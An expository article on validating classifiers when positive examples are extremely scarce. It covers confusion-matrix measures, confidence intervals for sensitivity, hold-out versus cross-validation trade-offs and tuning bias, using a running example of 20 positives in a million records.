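# Validating classifiers for extremely rare targets when positive examples are too few to hold out

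## What validating a classifier means and why rare targets make it hard

A classifier is a procedure for sorting cases into those that are the target someone is looking for and those that are not. Banks use classifiers to find fraudulent payments, hospitals use them to find patients who may have a disease, and intelligence agencies use them to search communications records for people such as terrorist couriers. Validating a classifier means estimating how well it will sort cases that were not used to build it. Building and validating a classifier both require confirmed examples of the target. Most targets have enough examples for both, but when there are only a handful, each example held out for testing leaves one fewer for building the classifier.

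### From scores to four counts

Most classifiers give each case a score, often an estimated probability that the case is a positive (an instance of the target) rather than a negative (any other case). In training, a developer supplies cases with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the scoring rule until the positives tend to score higher than the negatives. Someone then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it.

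A medical example shows what there is to count once the threshold is in place. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the results of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The test covered 894 women, of whom 434 turned out to have a malignant tumour. With the threshold at a 10% probability of malignancy, the results fall into four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

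| | Malignant (positive) | Benign (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

This table gives three measures. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%; the other 5% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives it flags, 164 of 460, or 36%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, 414 of 578, or 72%.

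Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged women who have cancer. They are easy to confuse because both have the true positives as the numerator. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs to know the precision. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, point out that precision depends on the base rate, the share of positives in the population, while sensitivity and the false-positive rate do not (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation). The 72% above comes from a group of women about half of whom had cancer. In a population with few cancers, the same model at the same threshold would have a much lower precision.

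Choosing a threshold means weighing missed cases against false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. A higher threshold would spare some women an operation but miss more cancers. Raising the threshold can lower both sensitivity and the false-positive rate but cannot raise either. A sensitivity therefore means very little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since flagging everybody gives a sensitivity of 100%.

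### Accuracy and AUC when almost every case is negative

The running example is an imaginary organisation with one million records, one per person. Investigators have confirmed 20 of these people as positives. The organisation treats the other 999,980 as negatives, although a few may be undiscovered positives. If all of them are negatives, the base rate is one in 50,000, or 0.002%.

Accuracy, the most familiar measure of performance, is useless here. It is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. A classifier that flags nobody gets 999,980 of the million records right, so it is 99.998% accurate. A classifier that finds all 20 positives with 100 false alarms would be superb, but its accuracy is lower, at 99.990%. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College contain a similar example, in which about 30 of a million emails are phishing attempts and a filter that always predicts "not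 phishing" is 99.997% accurate.

The imbalance harms training as well as the final report, because many training algorithms optimize accuracy or something close to it. Weiss, in *Mining with Rarity*, notes that when negatives outnumber positives nine to one, performance on the negatives counts nine times as much. In the running example, it counts 49,999 times as much. Weiss adds that when the imbalance is extreme, the finished classifier often contains no rule for the rare class, so its sensitivity is zero.

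A better summary is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the test above.

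The AUC compares positives with negatives pair by pair, so a classifier that gives everyone the same score gains nothing from the large number of negatives. The running example has nearly 20 million such pairs, but they are not a great deal of evidence because they involve only 20 positives. The AUC equals the average, across the positives, of the share of negatives that score lower than each one. With 20 positives, a single positive that drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.05.

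Researchers disagree about whether the AUC is a suitable measure for rare targets. Brabec and colleagues consider it usually inappropriate under heavy imbalance, because its value can depend mostly on false-positive rates too high for any practical use. Van Calster and colleagues answer that there are no grounds for calling it misleading, since it is meant to measure only how well the scores separate positives from negatives. But they also hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the running example, an AUC of 0.99 would be excellent by ordinary standards, yet the average positive would still have about 10,000 negatives ranked above it. The AUC also does not show how strong a flag has to be when the target is rare. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), at a base rate of 1% a classifier must be 99 times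 as likely to flag a positive as a negative for half of its flags to be correct. A classifier can have a respectable AUC without having any threshold that comes close to this ratio.

### Overfitting, and why the test needs unseen cases

Any of these measures can be calculated on the training records, but the result will nearly always be too good. Suppose the organisation has several hundred facts about each person. Some combination of those facts will fit the 20 positives closely by chance. For example, 18 of them might have changed their phone in the same month, for reasons unrelated to what makes them targets. The training algorithm cannot distinguish this coincidence from a real trait and includes it in the scoring rule. The rule then performs very well on the training data, but the coincidence does not help it identify targets among new people. This is overfitting, and optimism is the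 amount by which performance on the training data exceeds performance on new cases.

Having few positives makes overfitting worse. The TRIPOD Statement (*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*), a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, attributes overfitting to having too few positives for the number of candidate predictors, the facts the model may use. Labelling errors also do more harm when positives are few. In an illustration by Weiss, four mislabelled points don't change the learned boundary of a common group, but two are enough to make the classifier miss a rare group entirely.

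In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) ran simulations close to the running example. They used records of about three million mental health visits, with 149 predictors and suicide attempts as the target. They trained models on samples of various sizes and tested each model on 1.6 million fresh records, enough to treat its measured performance as its true performance. At their lowest base rate, a sample of 5,000 visits contains about 23 positives. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for a yes-or-no outcome, reached a true AUC of 0.533 after training on samples of that size, hardly better than chance. With a million visits at the same base rate, it reached 0.863.

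Overfitting this severe is avoidable. Ridge regression, a version of the same method that reduces overfitting by penalising large coefficients, reached 0.817 with the small samples. The simulations also supported a common rule of thumb that ordinary logistic regression needs at least ten positives per predictor, which would limit an organisation with 20 positives to two predictors. But the researchers could detect the gap between 0.533 and 0.817 only because they had a vast supply of fresh cases. Someone with 23 positives, all used for training, would have had no dependable way to tell which model was better.

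The basic rule of validation is to test a classifier on cases that the training algorithm has not seen. The simplest way is to set aside a hold-out set before training and use it only for testing. Another is cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and uses each part in turn to test a model trained on the others. Both are forms of internal validation, in which the test cases come from the same population as the training cases. External validation uses cases from another place, period or setting, and is usually a harder test.

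*Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which concerns a complication of stomach cancer surgery, reports a pooled AUC of 0.856 in internal validation and 0.795 in external validation for six models that had undergone both. The reviewers attributed the drop to overfitting. They may be right, but external validation also brings in different patients and surgeons, either of which could lower the AUC of a model that had not overfitted. The difference was also not statistically significant. The gap ranged from 0.002 to 0.12 across the six models, so a developer cannot replace the external test by subtracting a standard allowance from the internal result.

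### Three kinds of scarcity

People call a target "rare" in at least three different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

In the first case, such as card fraud, the base rate is low but positives are plentiful. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (European Banking Authority and European Central Bank, 2025) states that about 17.06 million of some 111.05 billion transactions in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, which is 0.015%, or one in 6,500. A developer with access to all of them could put 1% of the frauds into a hold-out set and have about 170,000 positives to test on. False alarms can still easily outnumber true ones because the base rate is low, but the developer can measure sensitivity.

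Another difficulty is that some targets have few positives in total. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* analyzed the Orphanet database and found that 84.5% of the rare diseases it covered had a prevalence below one case per million people. A country of 60 million would be expected to have fewer than 60 living patients with such a disease, and collecting the records of every healthy citizen would not add any positive examples.

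Weiss called this the distinction between relative and absolute rarity, and observed that a class making up 1% of a dataset means something quite different in a thousand entries than in ten million. Later writers have not always kept to it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) grades rarity by percentage alone, calling anything up to 1% "extremely rare" and anything from 1% to 5% "very rare". By this scale card fraud, with its 17 million examples a year, is "extremely rare", while oil spills in a well-known collection of satellite images are only "very rare", because 41 of the 937 images (4.4%) show a slick. For validation the order should be reversed, because having only 41 positives is a serious constraint and having 17 million is not.

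Simulations by Minus and colleagues, which varied the base rate and the number of positives separately, support this. Error in the estimated AUC depended on the number of positives. Once the training sample had about 1,000 positives, the bias was close to zero and the base rate no longer affected it. Sensitivity also depended on the number of positives, and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) on the number of negatives. Of the measures discussed here other than accuracy, only precision depended on the base rate however large the sample.

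In the third situation, there are no confirmed positives of the kind that matters. A reactor operator may have thousands of records of small faults and none of a meltdown. Sensitivity to meltdowns is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Shyalika and colleagues mention simulated data as a way to predict events that have not yet occurred, but without a real event for comparison, it is hard to know whether the simulation resembles one. The same problem can go unnoticed in the second situation, because a positive class usually has subtypes and, as Weiss notes, the rare ones are hard to identify in real data. If twenty confirmed positives all belong to two or three familiar subtypes, a test on them gives no information about the others.

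### Twenty positives in a million records

The running example has the first two kinds of scarcity, and possibly the third. Its base rate is well below that of card fraud, and it has 20 positives in total.

The organisation has enough negatives to estimate the false-positive rate well. Brabec and colleagues warn that a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, measured on 10,000 negatives, rests on only ten false alarms, so one or two more or fewer would shift the estimate noticeably. With 500,000 negatives set aside, the same rate would produce about 500 false alarms, and the organisation would still have another 500,000 negatives for training.

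The organisation cannot do the same with its 20 positives. If it holds out ten, the classifier has only ten to learn from, and each positive in the test is worth ten percentage points of sensitivity, so the result can be 80% or 90% but nothing in between. Holding out five leaves more for training but makes each test case worth 20 points. Holding out 15 reduces that to about 7 points, but the classifier then has only five positives to learn from and may fail for that reason alone. If the organisation trains on all 20, it will probably get the best classifier its data allow, but it can measure sensitivity only on the training data, which gives a figure that is too high by an unknown amount.

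## How many positives a test needs and what training loses by giving them up

Suppose the organisation holds out ten of its 20 positives, trains a classifier on the other ten, and the classifier flags nine of the held-out people. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but with only ten people tested, this is only a rough estimate of the true sensitivity, which is the share the classifier would flag among all positives of this kind, including those nobody has found yet.

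### What ten test positives can show

If the test positives are independent draws from the positives the classifier will meet in use, the number it flags behaves like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. A binomial confidence interval gives the range of biases that fit the result. The exact version, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, leaves out only those sensitivities that would make the observed result too surprising. For nine hits out of ten, its lower end is the sensitivity p at which nine or more hits would occur just 2.5% of the time:

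10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.555

The upper end of the 95% interval is the sensitivity at which a test on ten positives would give nine or fewer hits 2.5% of the time. The chance of nine or fewer hits is one minus the chance of all ten, so 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p = 0.997. The interval therefore runs from about 56% to 99.7%, which means the classifier may miss anywhere from three in a thousand positives to nearly half of them.

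The interval shrinks slowly as positives are added. All the results below have the same measured sensitivity of 90%:

| Positives flagged | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 56% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 98.8% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

The formula in most introductory textbooks, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, does badly with so few cases because it assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. For nine hits out of ten it gives 71% to 109%, and for ten out of ten it gives 100% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models with 3 to 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also consider the exact interval too wide, and recommend either the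 Wilson interval (a corrected approximation) or a Bayesian one. For nine out of ten, these give about 60% to 98% and 59% to 98%, so the choice between them makes little difference. An organisation that wants a guarantee has a reason to keep the exact interval, which contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

### No misses and the rule of three

Sometimes the organisation only needs an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent positives is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so the limit after a test with no misses is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and engineers apply the same arithmetic to machines that have run without failure.

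With ten positives and no misses, the rule puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 30%. The exact figure is 26%, since the approximation is a little too cautious when n is small. Solving the exact equation for n shows how many positives it takes to support a given claim at 95% one-sided confidence:

| Claim | Positives needed with no misses | Positives needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
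| Sensitivity at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Sensitivity at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The organisation cannot support even the weakest of these claims. If it tested on all 20 positives, left none for training, and the classifier flagged every one, it could claim only that sensitivity is at least 86%.

These numbers are also enough only if the classifier misses none of the positives, and a good classifier can easily miss one. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 97% has only a 17% chance of flagging all 59 positives, and even at 99% the chance is only 55%. Anyone planning to demonstrate 95% sensitivity therefore needs either a classifier much better than that or many more than 59 positives. The organisation must also fix the threshold before it looks at the test positives. Otherwise it could lower the threshold until no misses remained, which would invalidate the calculation.

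### Why forty records may count as ten positives

Suppose the organisation scored phones instead of people, and its ten test positives had used four phones each, giving it 40 positive records. If the classifier flagged them all, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 7.5%, but that rule assumes the records are independent. One person's phones reflect the same habits and contacts, so a classifier that flags one of them will probably flag the other three.

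Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. With k records per person, n records count as n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes for two records of the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 40 phones count as 16. If ρ is 1, they count as ten, and the upper limit on the miss rate returns to 26%.

Ten people are too few to estimate ρ well. Bowyer and colleagues examined a similar problem in language-model tests with several questions about the same passage. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between answers about one passage. In their simulations, intervals with this correction still contained the true value less often than stated when the test was small. It is safer to count people, or to count incidents if several of the people took part in the same one, because five members of one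 fraud ring may amount to little more than one positive. All the records of a person or incident also belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier can score a hit by recognising someone from the training data.

These intervals don't account for how investigators found their positives. If one informant identified all ten, the result describes the kind of people that informant knows.

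### Sample sizes in clinical validation studies

*External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the older rules of thumb for how many positives an external validation study needs. The usual minimum is 100 positives and 100 negatives. One textbook prefers more than 250 of each, and some researchers ask for 200 of each to draw a calibration curve, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs.

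Snell and colleagues tested these rules by simulation. They generated artificial patients for whom a model's predictions were correct by construction, and varied the base rate from about 5% to 50%, the spread of the predicted risks, and the expected number of positives from 50 to 800. For each combination they drew 500 datasets and recorded the average width of the 95% intervals. With a common outcome and widely spread risks, the interval for the AUC was 0.14 wide with 100 positives and 0.09 wide with 200. A width of 0.05 required at least 700 positives.

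The calibration slope, which shows whether a model's predictions are too extreme, often needed more positives. For an existing model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, Snell and colleagues calculated that 85 positives would give an AUC interval 0.1 wide, but that a calibration slope interval 0.2 wide would take 531. Since a single rule cannot suit both purposes, they propose replacing it with a simulation designed for the specific model. The researcher states the expected distribution of predicted risks and the precision wanted, simulates validation studies of a given size, and adjusts the size until the average interval is narrow enough. The method depends on assumptions about the new population, and because it targets an average width, some studies will be less precise than planned. Even so, it requires the researcher to state how precise the study should be, which a rule of 100 does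 not.

For classifiers with a threshold, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* aiming for a 95% interval no more than ten percentage points wide. Their formula requires s(1 − s)/SE² positives, where s is the expected sensitivity and SE is the standard error. A width of ten points corresponds to a standard error of 0.0255, so a classifier with an expected sensitivity of 90% needs 139 test positives, seven times as many as the organisation has in total.

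The formula relies on the normal approximation and can give far too small a number of positives when the expected sensitivity is very high. In an example by Whittle and colleagues, a model for patients with COVID-19 has an expected sensitivity of 98.8%, and the formula gives a requirement of only 19 positives. Even if the model detected all 19, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 82% to 100%. Whittle and colleagues warn that the approximation is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. They also expect other measures, especially calibration, to require a larger study.

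A low base rate greatly increases the number of records a validation study needs, but it increases the number of positives much less. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, gives sample sizes for validating a future model with an AUC of 0.7. The requirement rises from 416 patients (208 positives) at a base rate of 50% to 18,839 patients (377 positives) at a base rate of 2%. These samples are sized to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted positives precisely, and the number of positives needed for that levels off at about 385 as the base rate approaches zero. At the organisation's base rate of one in 50,000, a random sample would need about 19 million records to contain 385 positives.

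According to *powerROC* (2025), the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline now requires validation studies to justify their sample size. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) gives a direct formula for AUC precision, which researchers previously had to work out by trial and error. But some researchers still use the old rule of 100. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, a study of patients after a liver cancer treatment, used it to set a minimum of 400 patients, a quarter of whom were expected to be positives. Every one of these methods requires several times more positives than the organisation has, so it hardly matters to the organisation which one is right.

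### What training loses

A learning curve plots a classifier's performance against the size of its training set, so it shows what training loses when positives go to the test set. The curve typically climbs steeply at first, then flattens.

Juba and Le (2019), in *Precision-Recall versus Accuracy and the Role of Large Data Sets*, derived how much training data it takes to guarantee high precision and high sensitivity together. The number of examples is proportional to

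(d + log(1/δ)) / (με)

The total number of training examples required is (d + log(1/δ))/(με), where μ is the base rate, ε is the largest acceptable shortfall in precision or sensitivity, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. A small μ makes this total very large. But the expected number of positives in the training set is μ times the total, so μ cancels out, leaving (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Halving the acceptable shortfall doubles the number of positives needed, and a more flexible family of classifiers also needs more.

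This is a worst-case guarantee, and a classifier can do better on a target that is easy to recognise. Juba and Le also stress that negatives matter, because they rule out classifiers with too many false alarms. The organisation has plenty of negatives, so its constraint is the number of positives. Juba and Le ran one experiment on satellite images with a base rate of about 10%, increasing the training set from 643 examples to 5,149. The sensitivity of logistic regression rose from 10% to 45%, and its precision from 31% to 48%.

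### Dobbin and Simon's decomposition

Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, worked out how to balance the needs of training and testing. Their subject was gene-expression data, which has thousands of measurements per tissue sample but few samples. They assumed that researchers split n cases, train a classifier on t of them, test it on the remaining n − t, and then retrain on all n to get the classifier they will use. The test result serves as an estimate of the final classifier's accuracy, although the test was on a different classifier. Dobbin and Simon showed that the mean squared error of this estimate is proportional to a sum of three terms, A + V + B:

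- A is the variance among training sets. Different choices of t training cases produce classifiers with different true accuracies.
- V is the binomial variance of the test. A classifier with a true accuracy of a has a variance of a(1 − a)/(n − t) in its test result.
- B is the squared bias. A classifier trained on t cases is usually less accurate than one trained on n, and B is the square of that average difference.

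Moving cases from training to testing reduces V but increases B. Dobbin and Simon simulated data with 1, 10 or 50 informative genes and searched for the split with the smallest error. The effect size is the distance between the two classes on each informative gene, in standard deviations. Each cell gives the best number of training cases, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets. A plus sign means larger training sets did about equally well.

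| Total cases | Informative genes | Effect 0.5 | Effect 1.0 | Effect 1.5 | Effect 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 170 (86%) | 70+ (>99%) | 30+ (>99%) | 20+ (>99%) |
| 200 | 10 | 150 (64%) | 130 (94%) | 100 (99%) | 60+ (>99%) |
| 200 | 1 | 10 (52%) | 150 (69%) | 120 (77%) | 80 (84%) |
| 100 | 50 | 70 (64%) | 80 (>99%) | 30+ (>99%) | 20+ (>99%) |
| 100 | 10 | 10 (55%) | 80 (91%) | 70 (99%) | 40+ (>99%) |
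| 100 | 1 | 10 (51%) | 40 (63%) | 80 (77%) | 70 (84%) |
| 50 | 50 | 10 (59%) | 40 (99%) | 30+ (>99%) | 20+ (>99%) |
| 50 | 10 | 10 (52%) | 40 (78%) | 40 (98%) | 40 (>99%) |
| 50 | 1 | 10 (50%) | 10 (54%) | 30 (71%) | 40 (83%) |

In the cells with an accuracy near 50%, the best split can leave very few cases for training. With 200 cases, one informative gene and an effect of 0.5, it trains on ten cases and tests on 190. The problem is nearly unlearnable, so the classifier is almost as bad with 200 training cases as with ten. B is therefore close to zero, and only a larger test set reduces the error. This split minimises the error of the measurement, which is a different goal from getting a good classifier. Brun, Xu and Dougherty (2008), in *Which Is Better*, point out that someone who cared only about the variance of the test would train on a single case from each class, and would get an excellent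 estimate of a useless classifier's error.

When a classifier could learn from the data, smaller datasets generally needed a larger share of their cases for training, because the minimum number of cases needed to learn is a larger fraction of a small dataset. Dobbin and Simon recommend training on two thirds of the cases when there are at least 100 and the full dataset would give an accuracy of 85% or more. But the best training share on five real datasets ranged from 26% to 63%. It was low for a set of 131 brain tumours because accuracy stopped improving after about 40 training cases.

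With 50 cases, they advise against splitting off a test set and recommend resampling methods such as cross-validation instead. The best split is typically 40 for training and ten for testing, and even a perfect score on ten cases gives a 95% interval from 69% to 100%. (The one-sided calculation above gives a higher lower limit, 74%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

The organisation cannot use the splits recommended in this table, although the decomposition still applies to its case. Dobbin and Simon simulated only datasets in which each class made up between one third and two thirds of the cases, and their real datasets were in the same range. They describe a 90-to-10 imbalance as raising issues outside the scope of their paper, and a base rate of 0.002% is far more imbalanced than that.

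### Splitting twenty positives

To apply the decomposition here, replace cases with positives, and accuracy with sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate. The organisation's plentiful negatives allow it to set that rate accurately. The missing ingredient is the learning curve, so the values that follow are assumptions, chosen to resemble a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Average sensitivity is 50% after training on five positives, 70% after ten, 77% after 15 and 80% after all 20. The standard deviation among training sets is 15 percentage points with five positives, 8 with ten and 5 with 15. The first four columns of results are in squared percentage points, and the typical error is the square root of their total:

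| Held out | Trained on | A | V | B | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 354 | 9 | 388 | 20 points |
| 10 | 10 | 64 | 210 | 100 | 374 | 19 points |
| 15 | 5 | 225 | 167 | 900 | 1,292 | 36 points |

With five positives held out, nearly all the error comes from the small size of the test. With 15 held out, most of it comes from bias, because the test measures a classifier that averages 50% while the final one averages 80%. Holding out ten gives slightly less error than holding out five, but the difference is too small to matter given that the inputs are invented.

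The ranking changes if the target is easy to learn. Suppose average sensitivity is already 77% after training on five positives, 79% after ten and 80% from 15 onwards, with standard deviations of 5, 3 and 2 points. The typical error is then 18 points with five positives held out, 13 with ten and 12 with 15, so the largest test is best. The organisation would need to know its learning curve to choose the best split, but it could estimate the curve only by testing classifiers on the same scarce positives. Under both sets of assumptions, every split leaves a typical error of at least 12 points.

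The organisation could avoid the bias by deploying the classifier it tested instead of retraining on all 20 positives, but the deployed classifier would then be less sensitive. Under the first set of assumptions, holding out ten positives would mean using a classifier that finds 70% of targets instead of one that finds 80%.

A confidence interval around the test result does not account for the bias from training on only part of the data. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) shows this with 5,000 A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of something such as a web page. About 95% of the 95% intervals contained the performance of the method trained on part of the data. But the same results were substantially biased as estimates of its performance when trained on all the data.

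For models scored by squared error, McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, choose the test-set size that minimises the expected loss plus the variance of its estimate. In the simplest case that variance is 4σ²/m times the loss, where m is the number of test cases and σ² is the noise that no model can remove. The best size depends on σ², which cannot be determined from the data without further assumptions. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that anyone who uses a conventional 80/20 split is making an unstated assumption about the noise.

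The balance also depends on the performance measure. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, developed a model to predict death after a heart attack using data with 99 deaths and validated it on data with 95. They divided the uncertainty in each result between the two datasets. The validation data accounted for 64% of the variance in the AUC but only 22% of the variance in the calibration slope. More test positives would therefore help someone who mainly needs a good ranking, while someone who needs accurate probabilities would gain more from a better model. Each dataset had roughly five times as many positives as the organisation has altogether, yet the 95% interval for the AUC still ran from 0.72 to 0.84 when it included the uncertainty from both.

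### Whether to lock a few positives away

Some researchers would still hold out a few positives and let no one touch them until the end. Dobbin and Simon explain that analysts have often misused resampling methods and produced highly biased estimates, and that many journals and reviewers now distrust cross-validation and insist on cases that played no part in developing the classifier. When several groups are competing to build a classifier, a neutral party can keep the test set under "lock and key" so that no analyst can tune a classifier to the test cases, even by accident.

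Brun and colleagues argue that whether holding out data is the more conservative choice depends on the size of the test set, because performance estimates from a small test set have high variance. An unlucky split can also make both the training set and the test set unrepresentative. The organisation might then discard a good classifier because it failed the test.

Five locked positives would give little protection. If the organisation accepts any classifier that flags at least four of the five, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 50% would pass 19% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail 8% of the time. If five teams each submitted a classifier with 50% sensitivity, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 65%.

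Brun and colleagues also compared the two approaches in simulations with 200 cases. They calculated an upper 95% limit on each classifier's true error, so an approach scored well only if it produced a good classifier and measured its error precisely. In every comparison, holding out data gave a higher average limit than training on all the cases and estimating the error by resampling or a related method. The gap was sometimes small. In a model built from breast cancer data, the limit was 21.6% with a hold-out and 20.7% without one. The simulations show that holding out data is statistically wasteful, but they assumed that analysts resampled correctly, selecting predictors afresh in each round, so they leave open the concern about misuse.

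For the organisation, the statistical objection seems stronger. Five locked positives cannot measure sensitivity, and withholding them removes a quarter of the training examples. They could expose a gross error. If cross-validation had suggested a sensitivity of 95%, and the classifier then flagged only two of the five, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, because a classifier with that sensitivity would do that badly only about once in 900 tests. But the five positives would probably not reveal that the true sensitivity was 80% rather than 95%.

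Holding out negatives harms training much less than holding out positives, because the organisation has plenty of negatives to spare. The organisation can also freeze the classifier now and test it on any positives that investigators confirm later, without taking any from training. This works only if the investigators find those people without the classifier's help. If they follow up its flags, the new positives will mostly be people it has already flagged, and the test will greatly overstate its sensitivity.

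## Testing without a separate test set: cross-validation and the bootstrap

Cross-validation lets the organisation test on all 20 positives and still train its final classifier on all 20. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the million records at random into five equal parts, or folds, with four positives and about 200,000 negatives in each.
2. Train a classifier on four of the folds, which contain 16 positives.
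3. Use it to score the records in the remaining fold.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, so that every record gets a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
5. Count the positives that the classifiers flagged. If they flagged 16 of the 20, the estimated sensitivity is 80%.
6. Train the final classifier on all the records.

The five classifiers may score on different scales, so each needs its own threshold. The organisation can set each threshold to flag the same share of negatives, such as one in a thousand.

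*Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) calls it a fundamental misconception that cross-validation produces a classifier ready for use. The five classifiers trained in five-fold cross-validation only show how well the training procedure works, and the developer can then discard them.

The estimate tends to be slightly too low, because each of these classifiers trains on 16 positives instead of 20. If sensitivity rises from 77% with 15 training positives to 80% with 20, as the earlier example assumed, the shortfall is about two percentage points. Holding out ten positives in that example lowered sensitivity by ten points and tested on only half as many positives as cross-validation does. More folds shrink the shortfall further, up to leave-one-out, where each fold is a single case.

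### Dividing a few positives among folds

Dividing the data at random can leave a fold with no positives, and neither sensitivity nor the AUC is defined for that fold. With 20 positives and ten folds, there is a 79% chance that at least one fold has no positives. With only five positives, at least five of the ten folds will have none.

Stratified cross-validation divides the positives and negatives separately, so that each fold gets its share of both. Wilimitis and Walsh consider this necessary when classes are highly imbalanced. It would give the organisation two positives in each of ten folds. Each fold needs at least one positive, so someone with only five should use at most five folds. Even with stratification, results for single folds mean little, because a fold with two positives can only have a sensitivity of 0%, 50% or 100%. Counting hits across all the folds is better.

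As with a hold-out set, records from the same person or incident have to stay together, so they all go in the same fold. Wilimitis and Walsh found a negligible difference between splitting by patient and splitting by hospital visit, but they suspect this was because their patients had few repeat visits or each patient's visits had little in common. Four phones belonging to one person would probably be much more alike than those visits.

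Grouping can make the folds very uneven. If the 20 positives came from six incidents, at most six folds could contain any positives. If one incident involved ten of them, the classifier tested on that incident would have only the other ten positives to learn from. Its result would probably be worse, but would show whether it can find people from an unfamiliar incident.

### Tuning on the same positives

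Most training algorithms have settings that the developer must choose, such as how heavily ridge regression penalises large coefficients. Developers often try several settings, keep the one with the best cross-validation result, and report that result as the classifier's performance. The reported figure is then too high, because the chosen setting may have done well on these positives by chance. Suppose ten versions of a classifier all have a true sensitivity of 80%. If their results were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one would flag 19 or more of the 20 positives, for an apparent sensitivity of 95% or better. In practice the bias is smaller, because every version is tested on the same 20 people and the results are therefore correlated.

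Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this kind of bias on 2,047 public datasets. Choosing the best of ten configurations by test performance raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.040 over an honest estimate for a randomly picked configuration. On datasets cut down to 50 rows, the increase was 0.115. With 10,000 rows, where luck matters much less, an increase of about 0.04 remained, so part of the 0.115 was a real improvement from choosing a better configuration and the rest was probably luck.

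Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by tuning separately within each training set. The organisation sets aside an outer fold with four positives and runs a second, four-fold cross-validation on the other 16 to choose the settings. It then trains a classifier with those settings on all 16 positives and tests it on the outer fold. After doing this for each outer fold, it runs the same tuning procedure on all 20 positives to produce the final classifier. However, the inner classifiers learn from only 12 positives, and the best settings for 12 may not be the best for 20. Comparing ten settings would also mean training 205 classifiers before the final round of tuning.

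Wilimitis and Walsh found that nesting made little difference when they predicted deaths in intensive care. The AUC was 0.814 with nested cross-validation and between 0.818 and 0.821 with the simpler methods. But their data contained 4,320 deaths, and they tried relatively few settings. They still recommend nesting when there are many predictors relative to the number of cases, as there are in the organisation's data.

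Choosing predictors needs the same care. If the organisation picks the ten facts that best separate all 20 positives from the negatives and only then runs cross-validation, facts that fit by chance will tend to fit the held-out positives too, because those people influenced the choice. Roth found that selecting predictors on the full data raised the AUC by an average of 0.018 in 49 datasets with many predictors relative to rows. Rescaling the predictors on the full data, which doesn't use the labels, had almost no effect.

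### Repetition adds no new positives

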